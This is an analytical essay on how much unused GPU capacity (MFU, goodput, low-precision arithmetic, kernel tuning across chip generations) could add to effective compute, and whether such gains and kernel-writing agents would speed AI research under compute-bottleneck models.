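The tensor cores are idle whenever the chip does something other than matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the remaining time goes to operations such as normalization, which are limited by memory speed. Sparse models must also choose experts for each token and sort the tokens by expert, which adds about 9% to a layer's running time even after optimization.

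Small experts also make the multiplications less efficient. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory, and each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used for two FLOP per token in the forward pass. An expert that processes n tokens therefore does about n FLOP per byte of parameters, while an H100 needs about 295 to be compute-bound. If a chip processes 4,096 tokens and sends each one to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert gets 128 tokens and is limited by memory speed.

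If 64 such chips share the experts, each expert receives tokens from all of them, or 8,192 on average. That is plenty of arithmetic per byte, but most tokens must travel to another chip and back. Without optimization, this exchange can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. DeepSeek overlapped the exchange with computation, but this diverted up to 20 of each chip's 132 processors from arithmetic. Its pipeline also left the chips idle for 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step, or about 10% of the time.

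Uneven expert load also makes chips wait. If one chip's experts receive 20% more tokens than average, the other chips finish early and the group does its expert computation at no more than 83% of full speed. In the Allen Institute's tests, uneven load reduced throughput by about 9%.

Power and heat also limit utilization, because they hold the H100's clock to about 74% of its top rate under heavy load. At that rate, a dense model that spends 70% of its time on matrix multiplication can't exceed about 52% MFU, even with perfect kernels. The limit is 37% for a sparse model that spends half its time on matrix multiplication.

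These limits are rough, because the clock can rise when the tensor cores are less busy. They also change if engineers shorten the other operations or overlap them with multiplication. To reach 60% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic at the reduced clock, a run would need to spend 81% of its time on matrix multiplication.

### Code, hardware and model design

Better code can remove the gaps between kernels, fuse memory-bound operations, overlap data exchanges with computation and balance the pipeline. CUDA Graphs, for example, reduces the gaps by letting the CPU launch a recorded sequence of kernels at once instead of one by one. But it needs inputs of fixed size, and in a mixture-of-experts model the number of tokens each expert receives changes at every step. NVIDIA's engineers had to rewrite other parts of the software to use CUDA Graphs with these models. They describe many such conflicts,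 where removing one bottleneck makes another worse, so agents that can test whole configurations may find gains that separate fixes miss.

Software can't raise a chip's power limit or speed up its links. The H800's links inside a machine carry 400 GB per second instead of the H100's 900, so DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. Hardware may also explain unusually low utilization at xAI. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* relays a report by The Information that utilization in the Colossus data centers was about 11%, compared with 40% at rival laboratories. According to Bug.hr, one site mixed several generations of NVIDIA chips, and the faster ones had to wait for the slower ones. The network between sites more than ten miles apart added delays. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also cites the mixture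 of chips. Software could give slower chips less work, but a uniform cluster avoids the problem.

Newer hardware doesn't always improve utilization. In 16-bit arithmetic, Qwen3-235B reached about a third of the peak on both the H100 and the GB200, though the GB200 was 2.4 times as fast in tokens per second.

Other losses depend on the design of the model. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts, which could be on eight different machines, so DeepSeek limited the router to choosing experts on at most four machines per token. Each token then crosses the slow network between machines at most four times, and faster links inside each machine carry it to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic but restricts which combinations of experts the router can choose. An agent limited to rewriting kernels couldn't make such a change, and engineers have to show that it doesn't harm the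 model.

### Why lower precision raises the ceiling

Halving the number of bits in each number doubles a chip's peak speed, down to 4 bits on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Numbers with fewer bits also use less memory and take less time to send between chips. A run that uses fewer than 16 bits can therefore be faster than 16-bit arithmetic would allow even at perfect utilization.

Switching from 16 to 8 bits raises training speed by less than it raises peak speed. In NVIDIA's tests on the GB200, the switch raised throughput by 22% for both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of work that took 36% of the original running time would produce this gain, which is consistent with matrix multiplication taking less than half the time. *ZGCM-1* attributes a speedup of 1.5 times to its 8-bit software, equivalent to doubling the speed of work that took two thirds of the running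 time.

MFU falls when training switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, if it is measured against the peak of the format used. DeepSeek-V3 trained faster on the GB200 after the switch, but its MFU went from 38% of the 16-bit peak to 23% of the 8-bit peak. A low MFU in 8 bits is therefore not necessarily a sign of waste.

Four-bit training could raise the ceiling further. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) calculates that 96% of the arithmetic in a sparse Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters can run in 4 bits. But the researchers emulated the format on chips that computed in 16 bits, so they could measure its effect on learning but not on speed. If matrix multiplication takes half the time of a 16-bit run, making all of it four times as fast would make the whole run only 1.6 times as fast.

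Fewer bits mean larger rounding errors, which can slow learning or make training diverge. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%. The ZGCM-1 team had to suppress unusually large activations to keep 8-bit training stable. For 4 bits, *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports closing the gap to 16-bit training on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in a benchmark that requires the model to reach a fixed validation loss. Both 4-bit studies used models far smaller than Beam.

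### When higher MFU is a poor bargain

Developers want to train a good model with the least hardware time. Progress per chip-hour is proportional to model FLOPs utilization (MFU) multiplied by how much the model learns per operation, so a change that raises MFU by 20% increases the hardware time needed if the model then requires 30% more arithmetic to reach the same quality.

Sparse models are the main example of how a model with lower utilization can be the better choice. Meta states that sparse models reach higher quality than dense ones for a fixed amount of training arithmetic. If a sparse model runs at 20% MFU and a dense one at 40%, the sparse model is still the better choice if it needs less than half the arithmetic to reach the same quality. An agent told only to maximize MFU might make the model dense, or make its experts fewer and larger, and the result would be worse.

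Ignoring MFU is the opposite mistake. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares sparse models by loss, first per operation and then per unit of hardware time. One design learned more per operation for much of the run, although another caught up near the end. The second design also had a higher MFU, so it did about 1.2 times as much arithmetic on the same hardware in the same time. Comparing the two only per operation would have hidden this advantage.

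The ZGCM-1 team estimates that its model reached the same loss 4.2 times as fast as a comparable 16-bit baseline. The estimated speedup is the product of 1.8 from the Muon optimizer, 1.5 from 8-bit software, 1.4 from a form of attention that takes less compute and 1.1 from a change to normalization. Muon's factor, the largest, came from needing fewer training steps and would not raise MFU.

### How much compute the headroom is worth

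Suppose a cluster raises allocation from 0.80 to 0.90, goodput from 0.85 to 0.95 and MFU from 0.40 to 0.60. Its useful compute rises by a factor of

(0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.40) = 0.513 / 0.272 ≈ 1.9

On 10,000 chips, this is equivalent to adding about 8,900 more. MFU contributes a factor of 1.5, while allocation and goodput contribute 1.13 and 1.12. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the gain is worth

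12 × ln(1.9) / ln(5) ≈ 4.7 months

of growth, or about five months. At threefold growth a year, it would be worth about seven.

The assumed MFU of 0.60 is doubtful because no 16-bit run in the table comes close to it. ZGCM-1 reached about 59% of the 16-bit peak, but only by computing in 8 bits. A cluster that stayed with 16-bit arithmetic might reach 0.50, which would lower the total gain to 1.6.

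| Case | Allocation | Goodput | MFU, 16-bit peak | Gain | Months of growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: well-tuned dense training | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 1.2× | 1.2 |
| Middle, 16-bit arithmetic only | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 0.95 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 1.6× | 3.4 |
| Middle, probably with 8-bit arithmetic | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 0.95 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 1.9× | 4.7 |
| High: sparse training with much to fix | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.77 → 0.97 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 3.0× | 8.2 |

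The low case fits the view that frontier runs are already near the practical limit. Dense runs have reached 38 to 46% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), not far below the rough ceiling of 52%. Amazon's agent also found little or no speedup on two vendor-tuned configurations, but these were initially running at only about 60% of the vendors' published speed, so the code still had room to improve.

The high case is closer to Fu's view. It starts from values like Beam's and ends near NVIDIA's best 16-bit benchmark. A switch to 8 bits that added another 22% would make the total gain 3.7-fold, or almost ten months of growth. Fu also says that utilization is often below 10% when models serve users, and serving software can improve very quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes a 110-fold rise in throughput in 26 days for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on an AMD chip, through software changes that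 included 4-bit parameters. That rise was measured from the first working version, so the figure is weak evidence of how much mature training code could improve.

Fu was answering predictions that stalled chip progress would hold AI back. He discussed this disagreement with Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute, who wrote the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, in the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* Chip progress could stall while existing chips still have unused capacity. The recoverable part of that capacity would then be worth more, but it would still be limited.

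The published evidence best fits the middle cases for a large developer with experienced engineers and the high case for a newer team training sparse models. The largest companies rarely publish MFU for their current models, so their room for improvement could be well outside this range.

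## One-time gain or continuing growth

A one-time improvement in utilization permanently raises the level of effective compute, but utilization has to keep rising for compute to keep growing faster. Suppose a company's hardware grows fivefold a year, and during one year its engineers raise utilization from 30% to 60%. Effective compute grows tenfold that year and fivefold in every later year. From then on, the company has twice the compute it would otherwise have had, which equals about five months of growth.

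Utilization can't rise for long, because it is a fraction and can't exceed one. Faster growth reaches that limit sooner. Starting from 30%, utilization would reach 100% in about 13 years if it grew by a tenth each year, and in three years if it grew by half each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses kernels as its example of algorithms with limited room to improve. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, while some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

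But this ceiling applies to one model on one type of chip, and both keep changing. Engineers have to retune their code for each new chip. Agents may also make other vendors' chips usable, help design better chips, and make new kinds of models practical.

### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

The history of FlashAttention shows how quickly tuned code becomes outdated. The first version reached only 25–40% of peak speed on NVIDIA's A100. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) raised this to 50–73%, mainly by dividing the work better among and within the chip's processors.

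On the next chip, the H100, the same code reached only 35%, compared with 80 to 90% for good matrix multiplication kernels. The code relied on the older chip's tensor-core instructions and did not use the H100's ability to load data, multiply matrices and do other arithmetic at the same time. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) redesigned the kernel to do this in *FlashAttention-3* and reached 75%.

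That version doesn't run on Blackwell chips such as the B200, because they don't support the H100's tensor-core instructions. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) had to write a new one, FlashAttention-4.

| Version | Paper | Chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Previous version on the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | 50–73% | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | Up to 75% | 35% |
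| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | Up to 71% | Does not run |

Another problem, besides the new instructions, was that the B200's tensor cores are twice as fast per cycle as the H100's, but the circuits that calculate an exponential for every attention score are no faster. In a typical case, a block of 128 × 128 scores takes 2,048 cycles of multiplication and 1,024 cycles of exponentials on one H100 processor, and 1,024 cycles of each on one B200 processor. A kernel that alternated between the two could therefore reach at most 67% of peak on the H100 and 50% on the B200.

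FlashAttention-4 does both at once. It also calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials on the general-purpose circuits, using a polynomial approximation. NVIDIA's GB300 has exponential circuits that are twice as fast, so the best balance has already changed again. Even chips of one generation can need different kernels. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for consumer Blackwell chips can't make full use of the data-center version.

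The work between FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-4 kept utilization from falling but didn't raise it. The best speed rose by a factor of 7.1, from about 228 trillion FLOP per second with FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to 1,613 trillion with FlashAttention-4 on the B200, while the chips' peak speed rose by a factor of 7.2.

Once a kernel is well tuned, further gains on the same chip tend to be small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the B200. For causal attention, the kind that language models use, the average gain was only about 3%. Gains on a second benchmark were larger, at 13% in the forward pass and 24% in the backward pass.

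*AVO* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for attention kernels, attributes progress beyond FlashAttention-4 to hardware expertise, broad exploration and repeated debugging. Agents could supply much of this labor cheaply. But if attention reached the 80 to 90% of peak throughput that matrix multiplication achieved on the H100, it would run only 13 to 27% faster than FlashAttention-4's best result.

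### What a shorter tuning delay is worth

NVIDIA published the H100's design in 2022 and Blackwell's in 2024, and the matching FlashAttention papers each came about two years later. The actual delay was shorter, because customers received the chips some time after the designs appeared, and Zadouri and colleagues released their code before their paper.

FlashAttention-4 was at most 1.3 times as fast as its main baseline, a version of NVIDIA's own cuDNN library that users could have run instead. At that ratio, cuDNN would already have reached about 55% of peak. NVIDIA later added some of FlashAttention-4's techniques to cuDNN and got similar speeds.

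Suppose a chip is in use for 36 months and runs at 35% utilization until engineers have tuned its code, and at 55% afterwards. If tuning takes 12 months, average utilization is

(12 × 35% + 24 × 55%) / 36 = 48.3%

If agents cut the delay to 2 months, the average rises to 53.9%, and the chip does about 11% more useful work over its life. Eliminating the remaining 2 months of delay would add only another 2%.

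A shorter delay is worth more to a company that moves its main training runs to new chips quickly:

| Months in main use | Average with a 12-month delay | Average with a 2-month delay | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35.0% | 51.7% | 48% |
| 18 | 41.7% | 52.8% | 27% |
| 36 | 48.3% | 53.9% | 11% |

It is worth less for chips that a company buys late in a generation, because tuned code already exists when they arrive.

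A shorter delay helps with every new generation, but it is still a level effect. Suppose each generation has twice the peak speed of the last. Cutting the delay from 12 months to 2 lets every generation do 11% more work, but each still does twice as much as the one before. Growth is faster only while the delay is shrinking, and the delay can't fall below zero. At fivefold growth a year, a permanent 11% gain equals less than a month of growth.

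Agents would have a larger effect if tuning were becoming harder. If each new chip took engineers longer to tune than the last, utilization would fall over time and effective compute would grow more slowly than hardware. Agents that kept the delay constant would prevent that slowdown. The FlashAttention dates don't show the delay growing, since it was about two years for both the H100 and Blackwell, but two cases are weak evidence.

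### Making other vendors' chips usable

Chips from AMD and other vendors add training capacity only if someone writes fast code for them. Agents can already translate code quickly between some programming languages. In NVIDIA's *Automating GPU Kernel Translation with AI Agents*, an agent translated a matrix multiplication kernel from Python to Julia in about four minutes, using 78,000 tokens. It relied on 17 written rules, because small mistakes, such as overlooking that Python counts from 0 and Julia from 1, can produce wrong numbers without an error message. But both versions were for NVIDIA hardware and used the same tile-based programming model, so this was much easier than moving a kernel to another vendor's chip.

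AMD's programming language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA, and a tool exists that converts CUDA code to HIP. However, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AMDKernelVault* that converted code may keep tile sizes, thread groupings and memory layouts meant for NVIDIA chips. It may run slowly on AMD chips as a result, or not compile at all.

A team at AMD had language models write kernels from PyTorch programs and tested the results on AMD hardware. This produced 62,153 verified HIP examples, many of them variants of the same task. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained partly on these examples, solved 34.0% of the PyTorch-to-HIP problems on its first attempt. This was the highest share of any model compared, although it did not consistently write the fastest kernels.

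Larger agents do better on correctness, but a correct port may still leave most of the chip's capacity unused. In tests by Zang and colleagues, for example, Claude Code's kernels ran slowly on one platform.

Suppose NVIDIA chips make up four-fifths of a company's peak capacity and run at 40% utilization, while chips from other vendors make up the rest and run at 20%. Raising the other vendors' chips to 40% would increase the company's useful compute by 11%. The company can't repeat that gain on the same chips. It could buy more chips from other vendors, but their share of its capacity, like utilization, can't exceed 100%.

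The worldwide gain could be smaller. Other customers may already be using those chips, and if competing vendors depend on the same factories, orders for one vendor's chips can displace another's. Easier porting might still raise growth if more competition led vendors to lower prices or improve their chips faster, but the speed of a ported kernel is not evidence of that effect.

### AI-assisted chip design

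Utilization can't exceed 100%, but peak speed has no such limit, so chip design is a more plausible source of continuing growth. Novikov and colleagues report in a May 2026 post that AlphaEvolve proposed an unusual circuit design, which Google built into its next generation of TPUs. Google also regularly uses AlphaEvolve to optimize its TPU designs. The post gives no figures for how much the circuit improved the chip's speed, size or efficiency.

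A single better circuit is a one-time gain, even if every later chip keeps it. To raise growth, AI would have to find new improvements for each generation or make the generations arrive sooner. From the H100 to the B200, NVIDIA's 16-bit peak rose by a factor of about 2.3 in two years. The next table shows how two hypothetical improvements would change that rate:

| Case | Growth in peak speed per chip |
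|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | 1.51× a year |
| AI adds a new 5% to every generation | 1.55× a year |
| The same step takes 18 months instead of 24 | 1.73× a year |

If total compute grows fivefold a year, mostly because companies buy more chips, the extra 5% would raise the growth rate to about 5.1-fold a year, and the shorter cycle would raise it to about 5.7-fold. But faster design shortens the cycle only if factories, testing and data centers can keep up, and some of each generation's improvement comes from advances in manufacturing. AlphaEvolve's circuit is evidence that AI can contribute to a chip, but Google hasn't shown that its chip generations now improve more or arrive sooner.

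### Model designs that lacked fast kernels

A good model design can look bad because nobody has written a fast kernel for it. Suppose a new form of attention lets a model reach the same quality with 30% less arithmetic, but its untuned code runs at 20% MFU while the standard design runs at 40%. Training would then take 40% more hardware time than with the standard design, and researchers would probably drop the idea. If the new code also reached 40% MFU, training would take 30% less hardware time.

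In 2023, Dao noted that, as far as he knew, most large training runs still used standard attention, although researchers had proposed many approximations. Slow code may be one reason, but some approximations may also have produced worse models.

Better tools have already made it easier to try new designs. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in a language embedded in Python, which cut the time to compile a forward kernel from 55 to 2.5 seconds. Other developers have since built new attention variants on it without changing its core. According to the paper, people with only a few months of GPU experience can now contribute useful extensions. Agents that write kernels could lower the barrier further.

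Faster kernel writing could sustain growth if effective compute also counts better learning methods, because the arithmetic needed to reach a given model quality has no known lower limit close to today's values. The effect depends on what previously happened to designs that lacked fast kernels. If they were only adopted late, faster kernel writing shortens the delay and raises the level of effective compute. If researchers never adopted some good designs, it raises the rate of progress.

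Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If slow code had kept researchers from finding a fifth of the ideas behind such improvements, and all the ideas were equally useful, recovering them would raise the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to nearly fourfold. Nobody has measured that share. Agents that write kernels also don't supply the ideas, and researchers still have to test each design in experiments.

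### When better code produces better agents

So far, the engineering agents have stayed the same. But higher utilization lets a company train a stronger model on the same chips, and a stronger model may be better at engineering. It could then find further improvements, which would help train the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues analyze this loop with human labor and hardware held fixed. They ask how much a 1% rise in efficiency, which in their model includes better learning methods, increases the flow of new improvements. If the flow rises by less than 1%, growth slows down. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays constant, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates. The next table shows the yearly growth in efficiency for three strengths of this feedback, each starting at 50%:

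| Year | Flow rises by 0.5% | Flow rises by 1% | Flow rises by 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| 3 | 34% | 50% | 59% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 26% | 50% | 72% |

Utilization cannot exceed 100%, which would limit all three feedback loops. If utilization started at 25% and all the gains came from raising it, total efficiency could rise at most fourfold. The two stronger loops would reach that limit in the fourth year and the weakest in the fifth. Stronger feedback therefore ends the gains sooner, unless it also improves something without such a low limit.

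Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how strong the whole loop is today. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. They calculate that growth would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

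A loop below the threshold can still make a one-time gain much larger. On the same estimates, doubling utilization would allow a company to train a model about 4.5 points stronger. At 9% per point, this would multiply research productivity, and eventually efficiency, by 1.48. The next two rounds would multiply efficiency by a further 1.25 and 1.13, and the total gain, including the original doubling, would eventually reach about 4.9 times. If the engineers' productivity had only doubled over the 16 points, the total would be about 2.6 times. In both cases, each round adds a smaller gain until growth returns to its old rate, and most of the later gains would have to come from better learning methods.

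These totals assume that the difficulty of finding improvements won't grow faster than it did in the past. Agents may use up the easy improvements quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best arguments against acceleration. Agents also use compute. The paper quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents and similar uses grew 100-fold in six months. If each new improvement takes more agent time to find, the search can eventually use more compute than it saves.

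Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", periods of fast progress that end when AI has improved one part of the work and another part becomes the bottleneck. They suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. If they are right, the feedback will be strongest in the work where total gains are most limited.

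## Whether better utilization loosens the compute limit on research

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Suppose a laboratory's staff produce 100 ideas a month and its chips can test 50. If agents raise that to 1,000 ideas, the chips can still test only 50. The laboratory can choose better ideas and design better tests, but after that, further labor adds little. This is the compute-limit argument against the prediction that automated researchers will soon make AI progress many times faster.

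Better utilization weakens the argument because it lets the same chips do more. If useful compute rises 1.9-fold, as in the scenario where allocation, goodput and MFU all improve, the laboratory can run 95 tests. Agents that do systems engineering therefore supply some of the compute that other automated researchers lack, provided the laboratory uses the extra compute for research and compute is what limits its research.

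### How laboratories divide their compute

Laboratories use their chips for experiments, final training runs and serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The pattern was similar at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

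| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | R&D share of compute spending | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Unknown | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 60% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At least 66% | Unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | 95% | 12.3% |

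For the Chinese companies, the last column covers a full year, from October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and from July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai. Their other figures come from Epoch AI, which used stock market filings for them and press reports for Anthropic's 2025 spending.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of this paid for serving customers, and at least 66% for training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. If Anthropic divides its R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, about 60% of all its compute spending goes to R&D other than final training runs.

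These are shares of spending, and experiments do less arithmetic per dollar than final runs. According to Denain and Wu, research jobs use chips less fully because the chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. Suppose experiments take 90% of the R&D chip-hours at an MFU of 20%, and final runs take 10% at 40%. Raising the final runs to 50% would add less than 5% to total arithmetic, while raising the experiments to 40% would add 82%. Most of the potential gain is therefore in experiments, although many are too small to justify a human review of the faster code.

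### The constant-elasticity model

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research, it is

Y = (a × L^r + (1 − a) × C^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, L is the amount of research labor by people and AI systems, and C is the useful compute for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight a sets how much labor matters compared with compute, and r determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, the more common measure, is 1/(1 − r).

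If r is zero or higher, enough labor can make progress as fast as anyone likes. If r is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and the labor term disappears. What remains is a ceiling:

highest pace = (1 − a)^(1/r) × C

With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, the ceiling on research speed with today's chips is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers are added or how capable they are.

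Because the ceiling is proportional to C, 1.9 times the useful compute raises it to about 61. The immediate effect is much smaller. At today's labor, the pace becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9^(−0.2))^(−5) ≈ 1.36

or 36% faster. The gain grows as labor becomes more plentiful:

| Research labor | Pace with today's compute | Pace with 1.9 times as much | Gain from utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.0× | 1.4× | 36% |
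| 10 times | 2.8× | 4.1× | 47% |
| 100 times | 6.0× | 9.4× | 57% |
| 1,000 times | 10.4× | 17.3× | 66% |
| Unlimited | 32× | 61× | 90% |

The table assumes that all the extra capacity goes to experiments, that getting more from existing chips is as good as adding new ones, and that a and r stay the same even when labor grows a thousandfold. It also shows only the initial pace of progress, which slows again later if ideas get harder to find.

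The weight of 0.5 is a convention, and spending data suggest that compute should count for more. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company chooses its inputs to minimize costs, each input's weight equals its share of the cost. In Epoch AI's data, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and about $110 million on R&D compute, excluding final runs. For Z.ai, the figures are $72 million and about $160 million. Compute's share is about 70% in both cases. This is close to an older estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training a model.

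If compute has a weight of 0.7, the ceiling at r = −0.2 falls from 32 to 6, so labor alone can achieve much less. But the 1.9-fold rise in useful compute raises the pace by 55% instead of 36%. The more compute limits research, the more valuable it is to have agents working on utilization.

### How easily labor can replace compute

Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI research. The main positions are based on factory data, a small set of laboratory data and researchers' guesses.

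Epoch AI argues that compute could be a strong bottleneck, in a post quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by the research organization Forethought. The post cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and machinery in American manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. Epoch concludes that with such a value, progress driven by software alone would die out before AI became ten times as efficient. Forethought calculates that, for the same value, the pace of progress could never exceed about six times today's. This calculation holds useful compute fixed, so a 1.9-fold gain in utilization would raise the ceiling to about 11 times today's pace.

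Forethought doubts that the manufacturing estimates are a good guide to automated research. They compare situations in which the ratio of labor to machinery differs by about a factor of two, while automated research could increase labor by many factors of ten. Under the formula, doubling labor raises the pace 1.38-fold if r is −0.4 and 1.41-fold if r is −0.1. That difference would be hard to detect in most data sets, yet the first value caps the increase in pace at 6-fold and the second at about 1,000-fold.

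Forethought also has several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research:

- AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, which the manufacturing data don't cover.
- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips.
- Some ways of improving AI, such as better tools around an existing model, need few large experiments.
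- Over longer periods, industries find new methods that use whatever they have in abundance, and estimates of r move closer to zero.

Based on these arguments, Forethought puts r between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. It also suggests that values of r in this range would make little difference until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate their effect, because with a thousand times today's labor, the formula gives about 10 times today's pace for r = −0.2 and 32 times for r = 0.

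Forethought's list of things that abundant labor could do includes optimizing every part of the software, so its judgment that a ceiling below 10 is implausible already allows for some of the gain from better utilization. Multiplying Forethought's ceiling by 1.9 would count part of that gain twice.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how AI laboratories substitute between compute and researchers. They collected 27 observations of staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity of substitution.

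The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute depends on how compute is defined. When compute means the total used for research, the estimate is 2.58, which implies that labor and compute replace each other easily and that a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research. When the definition also accounts for the growth of frontier models and of the experiments on them, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

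Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate treats an operation in 2014 as equal to one in 2024, although better algorithms let researchers learn more from each operation. They calculated the price of compute from chips' speed and rental cost, so it misses any change in utilization over the decade.

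Their second model has an awkward consequence for systems engineering. It counts experiments relative to the size of the largest training run:

near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute / final-run compute

If utilization rises 1.9-fold everywhere and the company uses the gain both to train a larger model and to run more research, both parts of the fraction grow equally and the number of such experiments doesn't change. The number rises only if the company keeps its final run the same size, or if experiments gain more than final runs do. For example, if the MFU of experiments doubles from 20% to 40% while that of final runs rises from 40% to 50%, the company can run 1.6 times as many experiments.

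Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments can't be the main limit. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a strong objection to a model where such experiments are irreplaceable, but researchers could still need some of them.

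AI researchers disagreed widely in the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading companies considered a company where 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labor. Their guesses for AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast. With a = 0.5, these correspond to values of r from −1 to about −0.07, most of the range in dispute.

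Most of the five researchers thought the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments already existed. They expected small experiments to benefit most, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. One thought that GPU use was already highly optimized, particularly for large experiments, so better allocation would add little. NVIDIA later measured an average training MFU of about 20% in one group of clusters, so that view is hard to apply to research as a whole. Another researcher said that arithmetic with fewer bits was among the things still to improve, but that testing it would take compute.

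### Agents, customers and slow experiments

Agents use some of the compute they save. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Willison (2026) describes on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At $3 per GPU-hour, $600 would rent eight GPUs for a day, though the agents would be using fewer chips if OpenAI calculates spending at customer prices.

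Suppose agents take 20% of research compute. If they multiply research labor by ten, research moves at 2.4 times today's pace without better utilization and 3.6 times with the 1.9-fold gain. If they add only 10% to research labor, the pace falls by about 6% without the gain, because the lost experiments outweigh the added labor. Agents that write a lot of code but contribute little to research could therefore slow it down.

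Research also competes with customers for freed capacity. Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource for all workloads, and Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that customer demand "exceeds available compute". If 66 of every 100 chips did research and their useful output per chip rose 1.9-fold, the company could do the same research on 35 chips and move the other 31 to serving customers, leaving research output unchanged. If it moved only half of those 31, research output would rise 1.45-fold.

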